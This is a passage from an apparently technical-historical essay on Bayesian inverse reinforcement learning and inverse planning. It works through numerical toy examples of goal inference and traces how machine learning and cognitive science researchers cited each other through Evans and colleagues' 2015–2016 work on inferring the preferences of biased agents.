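Ramachandran and Amir also require a discount factor below 1. Setting it to 0.9 changes the posteriors to 0.82 and 0.95. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, but their result concerns observers who consider every possible reward function. An observer choosing between two ends of a row becomes a little less sure but still picks the correct end.

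### What a wider hypothesis space costs

A third hypothesis, equally likely at first, is that the person is indifferent between all the cells. Its reward list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so every step has a probability of one half. Adding this hypothesis lowers the posterior for the right-hand goal after one step from 0.88 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12 + 0.5), which is 0.59. After two steps, the posterior is 0.75.

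A fourth reasonable candidate is a person who would be happy with either end, with the list (0, −1, −1, −1, 0). This person is equally likely to go either way from the middle, and heads for the nearer end from a cell next to the middle.

| Equally likely hypotheses | Right-hand goal after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, right end | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| The same, and indifferent | 0.59 | 0.75 |
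| The same, and either end will do | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The evidence is the same in every row. A step right is 7.4 times as probable for someone who wants the right end as for someone who wants the left, but less than twice as probable as for someone who is indifferent. If the row were longer, two steps would make the right end at least 95 per cent probable if the left end were the only alternative, but it would take six if the person might also be indifferent. A more reliable person would help only a little. Even if they never made a mistake, each step would only halve the odds of indifference relative to the right end, so the posterior for the right end would be 0.67 after one step and 0.80 after two.

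The possibility that the person would accept either end is even harder to rule out. Watching the same journey for longer does not help, because from the second step on, someone who would accept either end behaves exactly like someone who wants the right end. The observer needs a new journey, such as one that starts one cell from the left end. If the person then walks right, that single step favours the right-hand goal by 7.4 to 1.

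These losses depend more on the prior than on the number of hypotheses. If the observer gives indifference a prior probability of 1 per cent and splits the rest between the two ends, the posteriors are 0.87 and 0.98, almost the same as when indifference is excluded. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the utility functions people attribute to one another are "much more structured and constrained" than those in conventional inverse reinforcement learning, and they built that belief into their prior.

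Most of Ramachandran and Amir's priors cannot express the assumption that exactly one state has a high reward, because they treat each state's reward as independent. If one simplifies their Beta prior to an even chance of a high or a low reward in each state, the probability that exactly one of the five cells is high is 5/32, or about 16 per cent. For the 153-square maze in the psychology experiments, it is about one in 10⁴⁴. The Gaussian and Laplacian priors have a different drawback. They are densest where every reward is zero, so they favour an indifferent person before the observer has seen anything.

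Priors can also assign different probabilities to reward lists that produce the same behaviour. With a discount factor below 1, a reward of 1 in the right-hand cell and 0 elsewhere leads to the same choices as a reward of 0 in that cell and −1 elsewhere. A Laplacian prior with σ = 0.25 nevertheless makes the first list about 400 times as probable as the second.

### New surroundings

A narrow prior also helps an observer to predict behaviour when the surroundings change. Ramachandran and Amir end their paper by asking how well the inferred reward function holds up if the learner's transition probabilities differ from the expert's. Skalse and Abate give a discouraging answer for rewards that may depend on the state the agent moves into. Under each of the standard choice rules, some of these reward functions produce identical behaviour in the original environment but have different best policies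 after any change to the transition probabilities.

This result does not apply to Ramachandran and Amir's rewards, which depend only on the current state, a restriction the two adopted to avoid overfitting. In the row of five cells, an observer who knew the person's exact choice probabilities in every cell, along with β and the discount factor, could work out all five rewards up to an added constant. A real observer sees only a handful of steps and cannot determine the rewards nearly as precisely. Even from a few journeys, the 2006 model could predict a straight path after somebody removed an obstacle, because Baker and colleagues had given it the costs of moving and a short list of plausible goals.

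### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals cannot be expressed as one reward per cell. If the person steps left from the middle and then walks to the right end, the observer in inverse planning can assume that they wanted to visit the second cell on the way, perhaps to post a letter. That goal gives the path a probability of 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the person only wanted to reach the right end.

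No list of five rewards can do as well, because the person was in the middle cell twice and went left once and right once. If a reward list gives the same probability p of going left on each visit, the two choices together have a probability of p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 per cent. Expressing the errand as a reward function requires a larger state that also records whether the person has visited the second cell, which gives ten states and ten rewards. Goals and reward functions are therefore equivalent only if whoever defines the states already knows which parts of the past might matter.

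The changing-goal model departs more seriously from Bayesian IRL, which assumes a fixed policy. The agent can change its mind, so the observer has to infer a sequence of goals, each with its own reward function.

Later cognitive models moved towards full reward functions. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum infer an agent's reward function together with its beliefs. Even so, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes Bayesian inverse planning as typically limited to a finite set of goals or to simple symbolic ones. It replaces these with short computer programs that can express subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints.

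### Mistakes now and mistakes later

Whether the agent's future choices are noisy or optimal changes how much an observer learns from each step. The next table applies three versions of the choice rule to the five cells, with the two ends as the only hypotheses. The third version describes the agent with a bonus for varied choices, whose behaviour matches Ziebart and colleagues' path model when moves never fail.

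| After the present step, the agent | Advantage of right over left at the middle | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts optimally (Bayesian IRL) | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Keeps choosing noisily (inverse planning) | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Gets a bonus for variety (maximum entropy) | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Starting in the wrong direction is worse for someone who will keep making mistakes, since the longer way back gives them more chances to err. It matters less to someone who enjoys variety, because they get some value from the detour. The gap between the first two rows widens as the agent becomes less reliable. When β is 0.1, one step right gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.55 if the agent acts optimally afterwards and 0.64 if it does not.

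In this row the versions agree about which goal is more likely, but they can disagree. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with changes, where a missed connection makes the journey longer. Suppose the direct train takes 2.1 hours. The other route takes one hour to an interchange, then one more hour, or three if the traveller boards the wrong train. With β at 1 per hour, a traveller who will act optimally at the interchange chooses the faster route 52 per cent of the time. A traveller who expects to choose noisily there as well chooses it 47 per cent of the time. An observer who watched the second traveller for many mornings and applied Ramachandran and Amir's rule would conclude that the traveller dislikes changing trains.

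Skalse and Abate prove when such an error is harmless. An observer who uses Ramachandran and Amir's rule will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, provided the real agent takes the best action most often in every state and takes every action sometimes. The second traveller breaks the first condition. If the observer wants the reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β.

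Some later psychological models use optimal Q-values too. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) bases the probability of an action on the estimated cost of the optimal plan that follows it, starting from the state the agent believes it is in. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper on teaching by demonstration that first appeared in 2016, combines optimal Q-values with a uniform prior over reward functions.

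### Summing, sampling and scoring

Inverse planning can check every goal because there are few of them. In the first 2009 experiment, the subgoal model considered three marked goals, each either alone or with one subgoal anywhere else in the maze, for at most 459 hypotheses. If Bayesian IRL allowed just 21 levels of reward for each of the maze's 153 squares, there would be about 10²⁰² reward functions. No computer can sum over that many, so Ramachandran and Amir need PolicyWalk.

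The two models are also tested on different things. Baker and colleagues report correlations with people's ratings, and a correlation does not change if all of a model's probabilities move towards the middle by the same proportion. A model could therefore be much less confident than people are and still correlate perfectly with their ratings, so the high correlations are better evidence that the model matches which goals people find more likely than how sure they are.

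Ramachandran and Amir measure the straight-line distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones. This distance can be misleading. As Skalse and Abate point out, two reward functions can be far apart and rank every policy identically, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. In the five-cell example, suppose the true rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The rewards (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) lead to exactly the same behaviour but lie 2.24 away, while (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which sends the person to the wrong end, lies only 1.41 away. The 2007 paper also measures the loss from following the learned policy, which avoids this problem and is better evidence that the method worked.

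### Does path counting matter for goals?

Ziebart and colleagues raised their objection about junctions against Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule, but it also applies to inverse planning, which uses a rule of the same form. The objection matters for goal inference when the possible goals differ in how many good routes lead to them.

The mazes in the psychology experiments can produce such cases because agents could move diagonally. Suppose one possible goal lies six squares east and one square north of the agent, so the shortest route takes five steps east and one diagonal step, in any of six orders. A second possible goal lies exactly north-east, so the shortest route uses only diagonal steps. A reliable agent takes a first step diagonally. If it is heading for the first goal, the per-action rule gives this step a probability of one half, because a step east would be just as good. The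 path model gives it one sixth, because only one of the six routes starts that way. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the first goal now has a probability of 33 per cent under the per-action rule and 14 per cent under the path model.

The experiments from 2006 to 2009 do not test the two models against each other, because all of the models that Baker and colleagues compared use the per-action rule and differ only in their assumptions about goals. The taxi data cannot show which model better describes observers either, because they record how drivers choose routes, whereas inverse planning is a theory of how observers think other people choose. An observer may well regard six orderings of the same steps as one route, as people seemed to do in Bobu and colleagues' study of near-identical paths. Counting all six would then make the model worse. Ratia and colleagues similarly argue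 that, in inverse reinforcement learning generally, whether a method should reproduce the best policy or the distribution over paths depends on the task.

Machine learning researchers have taken the objection further. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) sorts demonstrations into groups with different reward functions, a task much like goal inference, and uses a path-level likelihood to avoid the bias. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) applies the path-level rule directly to goals:

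P(g | path) ∝ P(g) exp(total reward of the path under g − log Z_g)

Z_g sums the exponentiated rewards of all possible paths under goal g, so a goal gains support only if the observed path has a high reward compared with the alternatives. Z_g is hard to estimate in large problems, so the 2025 method trains an approximate posterior over goals instead.

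## Who cited whom before 2015

The MIT psychologists cited Ng and Russell in their first inverse planning paper, in 2006, and presented their work as building partly on inverse reinforcement learning. The earliest clear citation in the other direction is by Ratia and colleagues, in February 2012. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa used ideas from the psychology of action understanding to decide how a robot should move.

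The table lists eight papers by date. The only other new entry is *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* by Neu and Szepesvári (2007), whose method adjusts a reward function until the learner's policy matches the expert's.

| Year | Paper | Field | Cites from the other side | What its authors say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Machine learning | Two papers on human arm movements, none on goal inference | Simple reward functions can explain complicated movements |
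| 2006 | Baker and colleagues | Cognitive science | Ng and Russell; Chajewska and colleagues | Their own approach is "similar in spirit to IRL" |
| 2007 | Ramachandran and Amir | Machine learning | No psychology | Models of animal and human learning are a possible use |
| 2007 | Neu and Szepesvári | Machine learning | Neither Baker and colleagues nor the Budapest infant studies | Nothing |
| 2009 | Baker and colleagues | Cognitive science | Ng and Russell | Nobody had compared such models with human judgments |
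| 2009 | Ullman and colleagues | Cognitive science | No inverse reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| 2012 | Ratia and colleagues | Machine learning | Baker and colleagues (2009); Ullman and colleagues | Human action understanding "can be modeled as inverse planning" |
| 2013 | Dragan and colleagues | Robotics | The principle of rational action | It is an analogy for their own models |

### What the psychologists took from machine learning

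The 2006 paper has 14 references. Seven are psychological studies, mostly of infants, and one is a book by Dennett. Five come from computer science, including Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. The last is a paper on a model of imitation, written by a psychologist and two computer scientists.

Baker and colleagues cite Ng and Russell and propose to combine the "inferential power" of such statistical methods with the mental representations that psychologists and philosophers consider essential. The problem itself came from machine learning, so less of the development was parallel than it first appears. Within about a year of each other, the two groups separately added the combination of the softmax choice rule and Bayes' rule, neither of which Ng and Russell had used.

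Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also had a precedent. Baker and colleagues cite Ng and Russell as well as a 2001 paper by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit on learning an agent's utility function by observing its behaviour. Chajewska and colleagues started from a prior over utility functions and treated each observed decision as a constraint on which functions were possible. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, do not cite this paper, although it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Ng and Russell had published a year earlier. Some relevant citations were therefore missing within machine learning as well as between machine learning and psychology.

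In their 2009 journal article, Baker and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning as a keyword and introduce it as another name for inverse planning. Yet only one of their more than 80 references, Ng and Russell's paper, comes from that literature. They do not cite Abbeel and Ng's work on apprenticeship learning, or the papers by Ramachandran and Amir and by Ziebart and colleagues. They submitted the article in October 2007, nine months after Ramachandran and Amir's appeared, and revised it in June 2009, so they had time to add all three.

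Baker and colleagues followed other parts of machine learning closely, citing work on planning in large structured environments, games with several agents, and reinforcement learning with hierarchies of tasks, including a 1998 paper by Parr and Russell. All of this work could help build a more realistic model of the agent. They kept up with research on the forward problem, which they needed for future work, but not with research on new ways to invert it.

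They deal with earlier models quickly because, they write, nobody had compared those models with human judgments or explored the kinds of structured goals that explain how people understand actions. This criticism was fair to Ng and Russell, but it would have needed some qualification for Ziebart and colleagues, who had tested their model on thousands of taxi trips. Those data recorded how people drive, though, not how they interpret other drivers.

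### Imitation in infants and robots

The imitation model in the 2006 list is "A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots", a chapter by Rao, Shon and Meltzoff. Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist, had reported in 1988 that infants still imitate new actions a week after seeing them. The light-box experiment that Baker and colleagues simulated in 2006 built on his work. Rao and Shon wanted robots to learn from people in a similar way.

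In their model, the observer learns how an agent behaves for each goal it might have, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal behind a new action. Suppose that, on the street with seven corners, an observer has watched 20 people set out from the third corner for the grocer's and 20 for the bakery. If 18 of the first group and 2 of the second stepped east, and the two shops are equally popular, there is a 90 per cent probability that the next person to step east is heading for the grocer's.

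The calculation has the same form as inverse planning, but the probabilities come from counts instead of a model of planning. Baker and colleagues object that this takes a lot of observation, because the observer needs separate counts for each combination of position and goal. The street would need 14 sets of counts, and the maze in the later psychology experiments, with 153 squares and three marked goals, would need up to 459. They also object that stored policies fail when the environment changes, and the same objection applies to the counts.

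Verma and Rao supplied the missing planner in "Goal-based imitation as probabilistic inference over graphical models", which appeared in 2006 in the same volume of the NIPS proceedings as Baker and colleagues' first paper. Their agent first learns how its actions change its surroundings. To plan, it assumes it has reached the goal and computes which actions would most probably have led there. It uses these plans to learn a policy for each goal. It can then infer a teacher's goal from part of a demonstration and plan its own way there. Verma and Rao tested this in a simulated maze, and began their paper with the stages by which children learn to imitate.

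By 2006, Verma and Rao were already combining infant psychology and machine learning in one model of goal inference. Like the MIT group, they worked with goals to be reached rather than unknown reward functions, so their work belongs more naturally with inverse planning. Their purpose was different, because they wanted an agent that could imitate and did not ask whether people would draw the same conclusions from the same demonstration. In 2009, Baker and colleagues cited their work in the same sentence as Ng and Russell's, among the models that assume some kind of rationality.

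### What machine learning researchers cited instead

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, has 14 references, and none is about how an onlooker makes sense of an action. Six are about machines that learn from demonstrations, including a robot that learns by watching and programs that learned to fly and to drive. The only two about people, by Hogan in 1984 and by Uno, Kawato and Suzuki in 1989, are about what quantity the body minimizes when it moves an arm. Inverse planning did not exist yet, but Abbeel and Ng could have cited Dennett or the Budapest infant studies, the first of which had appeared nine years earlier.

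Ramachandran and Amir also cite 14 works. They say their method could help model animal and human learning, but the examples they develop are poker programs and the elicitation of preferences in economics. The related work they name outside computer science comes from physics and control theory. In physics, they point to inverse problem theory, which scientists use to infer the properties of a system from measurements. In control theory, Boyd and colleagues had solved Kalman's problem of recovering an objective function for one class of systems.

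Ramachandran and Amir credit Thomas Sargent with "Do people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality?" (1994), which John Rust wrote. They cite Russell's 1998 paper for their definition of the problem, and its reference list gives Rust's title the same date and places it directly above an entry by Sargent. Russell's list also describes the paper as submitted to the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which Ramachandran and Amir give as the place of publication. They probably copied the title from Russell's list and took the name from the entry below. If so, their contact with the economists was second-hand, and they cited economics only because Russell had.

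That would also help explain why psychology is missing. Russell's list includes animal learning, the gaits of horses and economics, but nothing on how people attribute goals. Ng and Russell used the bee as their example in 2000. Anyone who followed the references from these two papers would have found work by biologists and economists long before work by Dennett or the Budapest group.

Neu and Szepesvári cited work on statistics, optimisation and topology, which they needed to calculate how a policy responds to a small change in the reward function. Two years later they applied inverse reinforcement learning to training parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Ratia and colleagues describe a strong connection between inverse reinforcement learning and tasks like parsing, where a program has to produce a whole structure rather than a single label. Researchers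 in inverse reinforcement learning were therefore exchanging ideas with other fields during these years, but mostly with fields that could supply algorithms.

### The same model without the citation

By 2009, the psychologists' model had become more similar to Ramachandran and Amir's. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman and colleagues apply the softmax rule to optimal Q-values, use a discount factor of 0.99, and compute the posterior from the agents' actions as well as their positions. The first inverse planning paper had differed from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on all three points.

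They also stopped treating a goal as simply a place to reach. A drinking fountain on a hot day, they point out, is rewarding only to somebody standing next to it, while a flower is nicest from close up but also pleasant from further away. They give each goal a reward that falls off steadily with distance:

r(s) = max(ρ (1 − d/δ), 0)

Here d is the walking distance to the object, ρ is the reward at the object, and δ sets how far the reward extends. If ρ is 1 and δ is 2.5, the reward is 0.6 one step away, 0.2 two steps away and zero from three steps on. If δ is 0.5, only the object's square has a reward. Because the observer does not know ρ or δ, the model computes a joint posterior over the goal and these parameters, then sums over the parameter values to get the probability of each goal.

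This is Bayesian inference over a small family of reward functions. *Help or Hinder* has 12 references, none of them to inverse reinforcement learning. For the general method, Ullman and colleagues cite two earlier papers by the MIT group. One is the 2006 paper that cites Ng and Russell, so a reader had to go back one step to learn that machine learning researchers worked on the same problem. Inverse planning had become an established method within the group, and its origins had dropped out of the references. Tauber and Steyvers, at another university, used "inverse planning" in the title of a 2011 paper on social goals.

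Jern, Lucas and Kemp, also psychologists, presented a study at NIPS in 2011 on how people infer someone's preferences from that person's choices, which they called "inverse decision-making". The choices were one-off, such as picking one set of items over another, so the observer had no planning to invert. Their results supported the view that people reason backwards from a model of how others choose, and counted against a rival account based on combining features of the decision. The approach is closer to the economists' work on one-off choices than to Ng and Russell's work.

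Machine learning researchers meanwhile developed their own method of inferring simple goals. Michini and How published *Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning* at a European machine learning conference in 2012, and Arora and Doshi include it in their survey. Michini and How thought it was wasteful to search for one complicated reward function to explain a whole demonstration, so they divided the demonstration into groups of steps and explained each group by a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward.

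The number of groups does not have to be fixed in advance. Under their prior, a step joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. For example, if four steps so far belong to one subgoal and two to another, and the constant is 1, the next step belongs to the first with probability 4/7, to the second with probability 2/7, and to a new subgoal with probability 1/7, before the observer takes the step itself into account. Steps are more likely to join larger groups, which keeps the number of subgoals down.

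The changing-goal and subgoal models of 2009 rest on the same idea, that a few simple goals can explain a complicated path. But under the changing-goal model's prior, the agent usually keeps the same goal from one step to the next, whereas Michini and How's prior ignores the order of the steps. Under their prior, before the path is seen, a person who alternates between two goals at every step is as plausible as one who pursues the first goal and then the second.

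### Engineers begin to use the psychology

Ratia and colleagues cite the 2009 article by Baker and colleagues twice. In their opening paragraph, they give two motives for inverse reinforcement learning, modelling human and animal behaviour and designing intelligent agents, and cite the article and *Help or Hinder* in support of the first. They later cite the article for the principle of rational action, the assumption that the expert always tries to maximise its reward. They also discuss Ramachandran and Amir's method, so by early 2012 at least one group of machine learning researchers knew both Bayesian models.

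They made no further use of the psychology of how people judge goals, and their experiments compare algorithms on simulated experts. The group's background may partly explain the citation. The algorithm they study comes from a 2009 paper by Lopes, Melo and Montesano, and Montesano also co-authored the 2012 paper. Lopes and Melo had earlier presented work at a symposium on imitation in animals and artefacts, which brought together engineers and researchers who studied animal behaviour.

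A real use of the psychology came from robotics. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, by Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), considered a robot arm that helps the person steering it by remote control. The robot has to predict what the person is reaching for, and they based this prediction on inverse reinforcement learning. They proposed that the robot should take over more of the movement when it is more confident in its prediction, and tested versions of this on users. Srinivasa had already worked with the maximum entropy model as a co-author of a 2009 paper in which Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict where pedestrians would walk, so that a robot could keep out of their way.

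A year later, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied the reverse situation, in which a person watches a robot move. They distinguished predictable movements, which match what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible movements, which let an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. These are the forward and inverse problems again, since predictability involves inferring movements from goals and legibility involves inferring goals from movements. Dragan and colleagues modelled both by assuming that movements keep some cost low, and drew an analogy with the Budapest psychologists' principle of rational action.

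An example shows why the two properties can conflict. Two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. Suppose each 10 centimetres of movement has a cost of 1, a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, as in Ziebart and colleagues' model, and the cups are equally likely goals. The robot wants the right-hand cup.

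| Path to the right-hand cup | Probability of that cup, 20 cm forward | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61% | 41 cm |
| Swinging out to 15 cm right of centre | 76% | 46 cm |

The straight path is more predictable, and an observer who knew the goal would find the wider path only about 65 per cent as probable. But halfway through a straight reach, the observer can hardly tell which cup is the goal, and the wider path makes this much clearer. Dragan and colleagues' experiments with people confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict, and they concluded that robots that work with people must plan their movements differently. A 2014 journal article by Dragan and Srinivasa extended the work, again referred to action interpretation in psychology, and tested the movements on novice users.

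Dragan and colleagues use the psychological theory they cite to decide what the robot does, two years before Evans and colleagues' work on agents with human biases. The theory they name is the one behind inverse planning, not specifically the Bayesian version, so the date marks when roboticists brought together inverse reinforcement learning and the psychology of action understanding. There may be an earlier connection in AI planning. Ramírez and Geffner worked from 2009 on recognising an agent's goals with ordinary planning software, and in 2011 they extended this to agents that cannot see all of their surroundings. They used a softmax rule like that of Baker and colleagues, who had just named such agents as a direction for future research.

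### Why the separation lasted

None of the authors in the table explains the omissions. Apart from Baker and colleagues' remark about human judgments, the reasons below are inferences from what, where and when the authors published.

Timing and space explain some of the missing citations. Ramachandran and Amir presented their paper in January 2007, when the first inverse planning paper had been in print for about a year at most, so they may not have seen it when they wrote. Their paper is six pages long and omits some proofs for lack of space, so a missing reference is weak evidence of what they had read. Lack of space does not explain the omission in the 2009 article in *Cognition*, which is 21 pages long.

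The two groups' publication venues overlapped, so publishing in different places does not explain the citation gap well. Psychologists published inverse planning papers in the NIPS proceedings of 2006 and 2009, and NIPS also published work on apprenticeship learning in that period, including a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire. Ramachandran and Amir published at a general AI conference, as did Ziebart and colleagues. Baker and colleagues cite plan recognition papers from one of these conferences, AAAI, going back to 1986. Still, researchers who attend the same conference may not read each other's work, especially if they go to different sessions.

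The 2009 article has "inverse reinforcement learning" among its keywords, and Ratia and colleagues found it within three years. It is more plausible that vocabulary kept machine learning researchers from finding the psychology papers published before 2009, since "action understanding" and "goal inference" do not suggest reward functions. However, the first inverse planning paper also used the term "inverse reinforcement learning" in its text.

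The two groups' needs probably mattered more. Most inverse reinforcement learning papers after 2000 offered better algorithms for searching a huge space of reward functions. The psychologists had a short list of goals and could check every one, so they did not need a new sampler or a faster optimiser. This fits their references, which include the paper that defined the problem but not those that improved the search.

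In the other direction, inverse planning offered evidence about observers. An engineer who wants to learn a task from an expert needs to know how experts choose their actions, and a psychological experiment on what onlookers believe about a moving circle does not directly show that. Engineers also used different tests. In Ratia and colleagues' sailing task, one version of a rival method matched the expert's choice in 93.91 per cent of states and one version of their own method in 93.87 per cent. Their own method earned the same reward as the expert, −11.76, while the rival earned −416, because a few of its wrong choices sent the boat into the wind. Agreement with people is a poor substitute for performance in engineering, but it is the aim of a psychologist who studies how people judge goals.

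Ratia and colleagues also found a weakness in their own field's tests that resembles the psychologists' complaint. Many papers drew the true rewards at random, so an algorithm could do well just by finding the best state. Ratia and colleagues designed more structured grids, including one that rewarded the agent for following particular paths to a goal. Baker and colleagues had been using path-dependent goals since 2006, and machine learning researchers could have used them too, but nobody seems to have noticed.

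If the difference in needs is the main reason, engineers who cared what observers think should have been the first to make real use of the psychology. Dragan and colleagues fit this description. People watch their robot and infer its goals, so the robot needs a model of the observer. One case cannot establish the explanation, but the same reasoning suggests why the need arose later on the other side. Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, who co-wrote *Help or Hinder*, wanted to infer what people actually prefer, and an accurate model of the person acting matters as much for that as it does for any engineer's work.

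## Learning the preferences of biased agents, 2015 to 2016

The softmax choice rule allows only random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. An observer who relies on the softmax rule will conclude that this person likes smoking, and will predict the next cigarette correctly while being wrong about what the person values.

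The observer could instead attribute the smoking to noise by assuming a low rationality parameter, but would then have to expect the smoker to behave erratically in everything else too. Evans and Stuhlmüller make this point in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook they wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. They also give the example of a person who always plans to finish assignments early but finishes each one just before the deadline.

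Owain Evans, at Oxford, and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, at Stanford, wanted software to learn what people value so that it could make recommendations and eventually take over some of their decisions. A program that only imitated a smoker would order more cigarettes. Evans and Goodman had both co-authored the 2009 study of helping and hindering by Ullman and colleagues, so they came to the problem from inverse planning. In late 2015 the three wrote a paper on false beliefs and temptation, which Evans presented at the AAAI conference in February 2016. They also wrote a shorter paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, for a NIPS workshop, probably *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning*.

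### Hyperbolic discounting

A Markov decision process normally shrinks later rewards by the same factor at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $99 to them now. They also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31 days, since the extra 30 days shrink both amounts by the same proportion. Columbia University's lecture slides *Time Preferences* call this property stationarity.

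Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property. It divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. Evans and colleagues use the same sums with k = 1 and d in days. The $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

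The psychologist George Ainslie, whose book *Breakdown of Will* is cited by Evans and colleagues, writes that scores of experiments have found reversals of this kind. People showed them for relief from a loud noise and for money delayed by weeks or longer, but not for small sums paid out during a single session. Food that a person can eat on the spot is probably more like the relief from noise than like the small sums.

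### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans and colleagues use the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin's distinction between naive agents, who assume their preferences won't change, and sophisticated agents, who correctly predict their own future choices.

The paper illustrates the two with Alice and Beth, who are looking for somewhere to eat. Both think a vegetarian café is better than a doughnut shop, but the shortest way to the café passes a doughnut shop. Suppose each values a meal at the café at 20 and a doughnut at 11, with k = 1 and d in minutes. There are two identical doughnut shops, one slightly nearer.

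| Option | Minutes away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the direct route | 8 | 2.22 |
| Café by a longer route | 9 | 2.00 |
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.83 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 6 | 1.57 |

After five minutes on the direct route, a walker is one minute from the farther doughnut shop and three minutes from the café. The doughnut is now worth 11/2, or 5.5, and the café 20/4, or 5.

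Alice is naive. She sets out for the café by the direct route, expecting to get there, and ends up in the farther doughnut shop. A consistent person would not take this path, because one who preferred the café would have reached it and one who preferred a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop. Beth is sophisticated. She foresees that the direct route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 1.57 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route. If the longer route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

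With these numbers, Alice gives in to temptation only if the café is worth between 16.5 and 22. Below that range she goes to the nearer doughnut shop, and above it she walks past the farther one without stopping. Beth takes the long way round only if the café is worth between 18.3 and 22.

### What the observer infers

The model keeps the softmax choice rule and applies it to discounted values. In the notation used earlier, with U for the utility of an action, which plays the part of the reward, it is

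P_d(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_d(s, a)), with Q_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of Q_{d+1}(s′, a′)

Here d is how many steps ahead the agent is imagining, so it is 0 for the step it is about to take. The two types differ only in how they imagine choosing the next action a′. The naive agent expects to use P_{d+1}, which keeps the discounts as they look from the present. The sophisticated agent expects to use P_0, the rule both types will actually follow when the time comes.

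If k is 0, the agent has no bias and the formula reduces to the one Baker and colleagues used in 2006, in which the agent expects to keep making random mistakes.

Agents can also be wrong about the world. The model represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities over the possible states, for example a 90 per cent chance that the noodle shop is open. The agent plans using these beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule when it observes something new, such as a closed door.

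The observer therefore has five things to infer together: the agent's utilities, its initial beliefs, its type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), its impatience k and its rationality parameter β. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Restrict each continuous quantity to a grid of values within fixed limits, all equally likely beforehand.
2. For every combination of values, solve the agent's planning problem to find the probability of each action.
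3. Apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions, as in the earlier models.

Evans and colleagues wrote the agent as a short program in WebPPL, a language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had designed for probabilistic models. The agent consists of two functions that call each other. One chooses an action, and the other computes that action's expected utility by simulating later choices. Because WebPPL runs the inference automatically, a researcher can add a bias by changing only the agent's program.

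Assuming Alice knows which restaurants are open, the model infers from her path that either she is naive or her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut shop, but not much more.

Beth's path becomes more ambiguous once the observer allows for false beliefs. Suppose her route also leads towards a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. In the model, the second explanation links two unknowns, her belief about the shop and how much she likes noodles. If she was confident the shop was open, her path is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the path gives no information about how much she likes them.

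### Comparing the model with people

Alice and Beth are invented characters, so they have no true preferences to check the model against. In *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, Kumar (2016) explains that the researchers treated human judgment as the "gold standard" for simple everyday situations. They recruited their judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The MIT group had used the same test to explain people's judgments, but Evans and colleagues used it to check an algorithm's conclusions, taking people's agreement as evidence that the conclusions were right.

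In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and two earlier trips had suggested that the walker preferred the café. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated four explanations that the researchers had picked from the most common answers in a pilot study. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. The alternatives were that the walker wanted a change, or simply liked doughnuts or long walks. The result shows that people accept temptation as an explanation when it is offered to them and the earlier trips have made a simple liking for doughnuts less likely.

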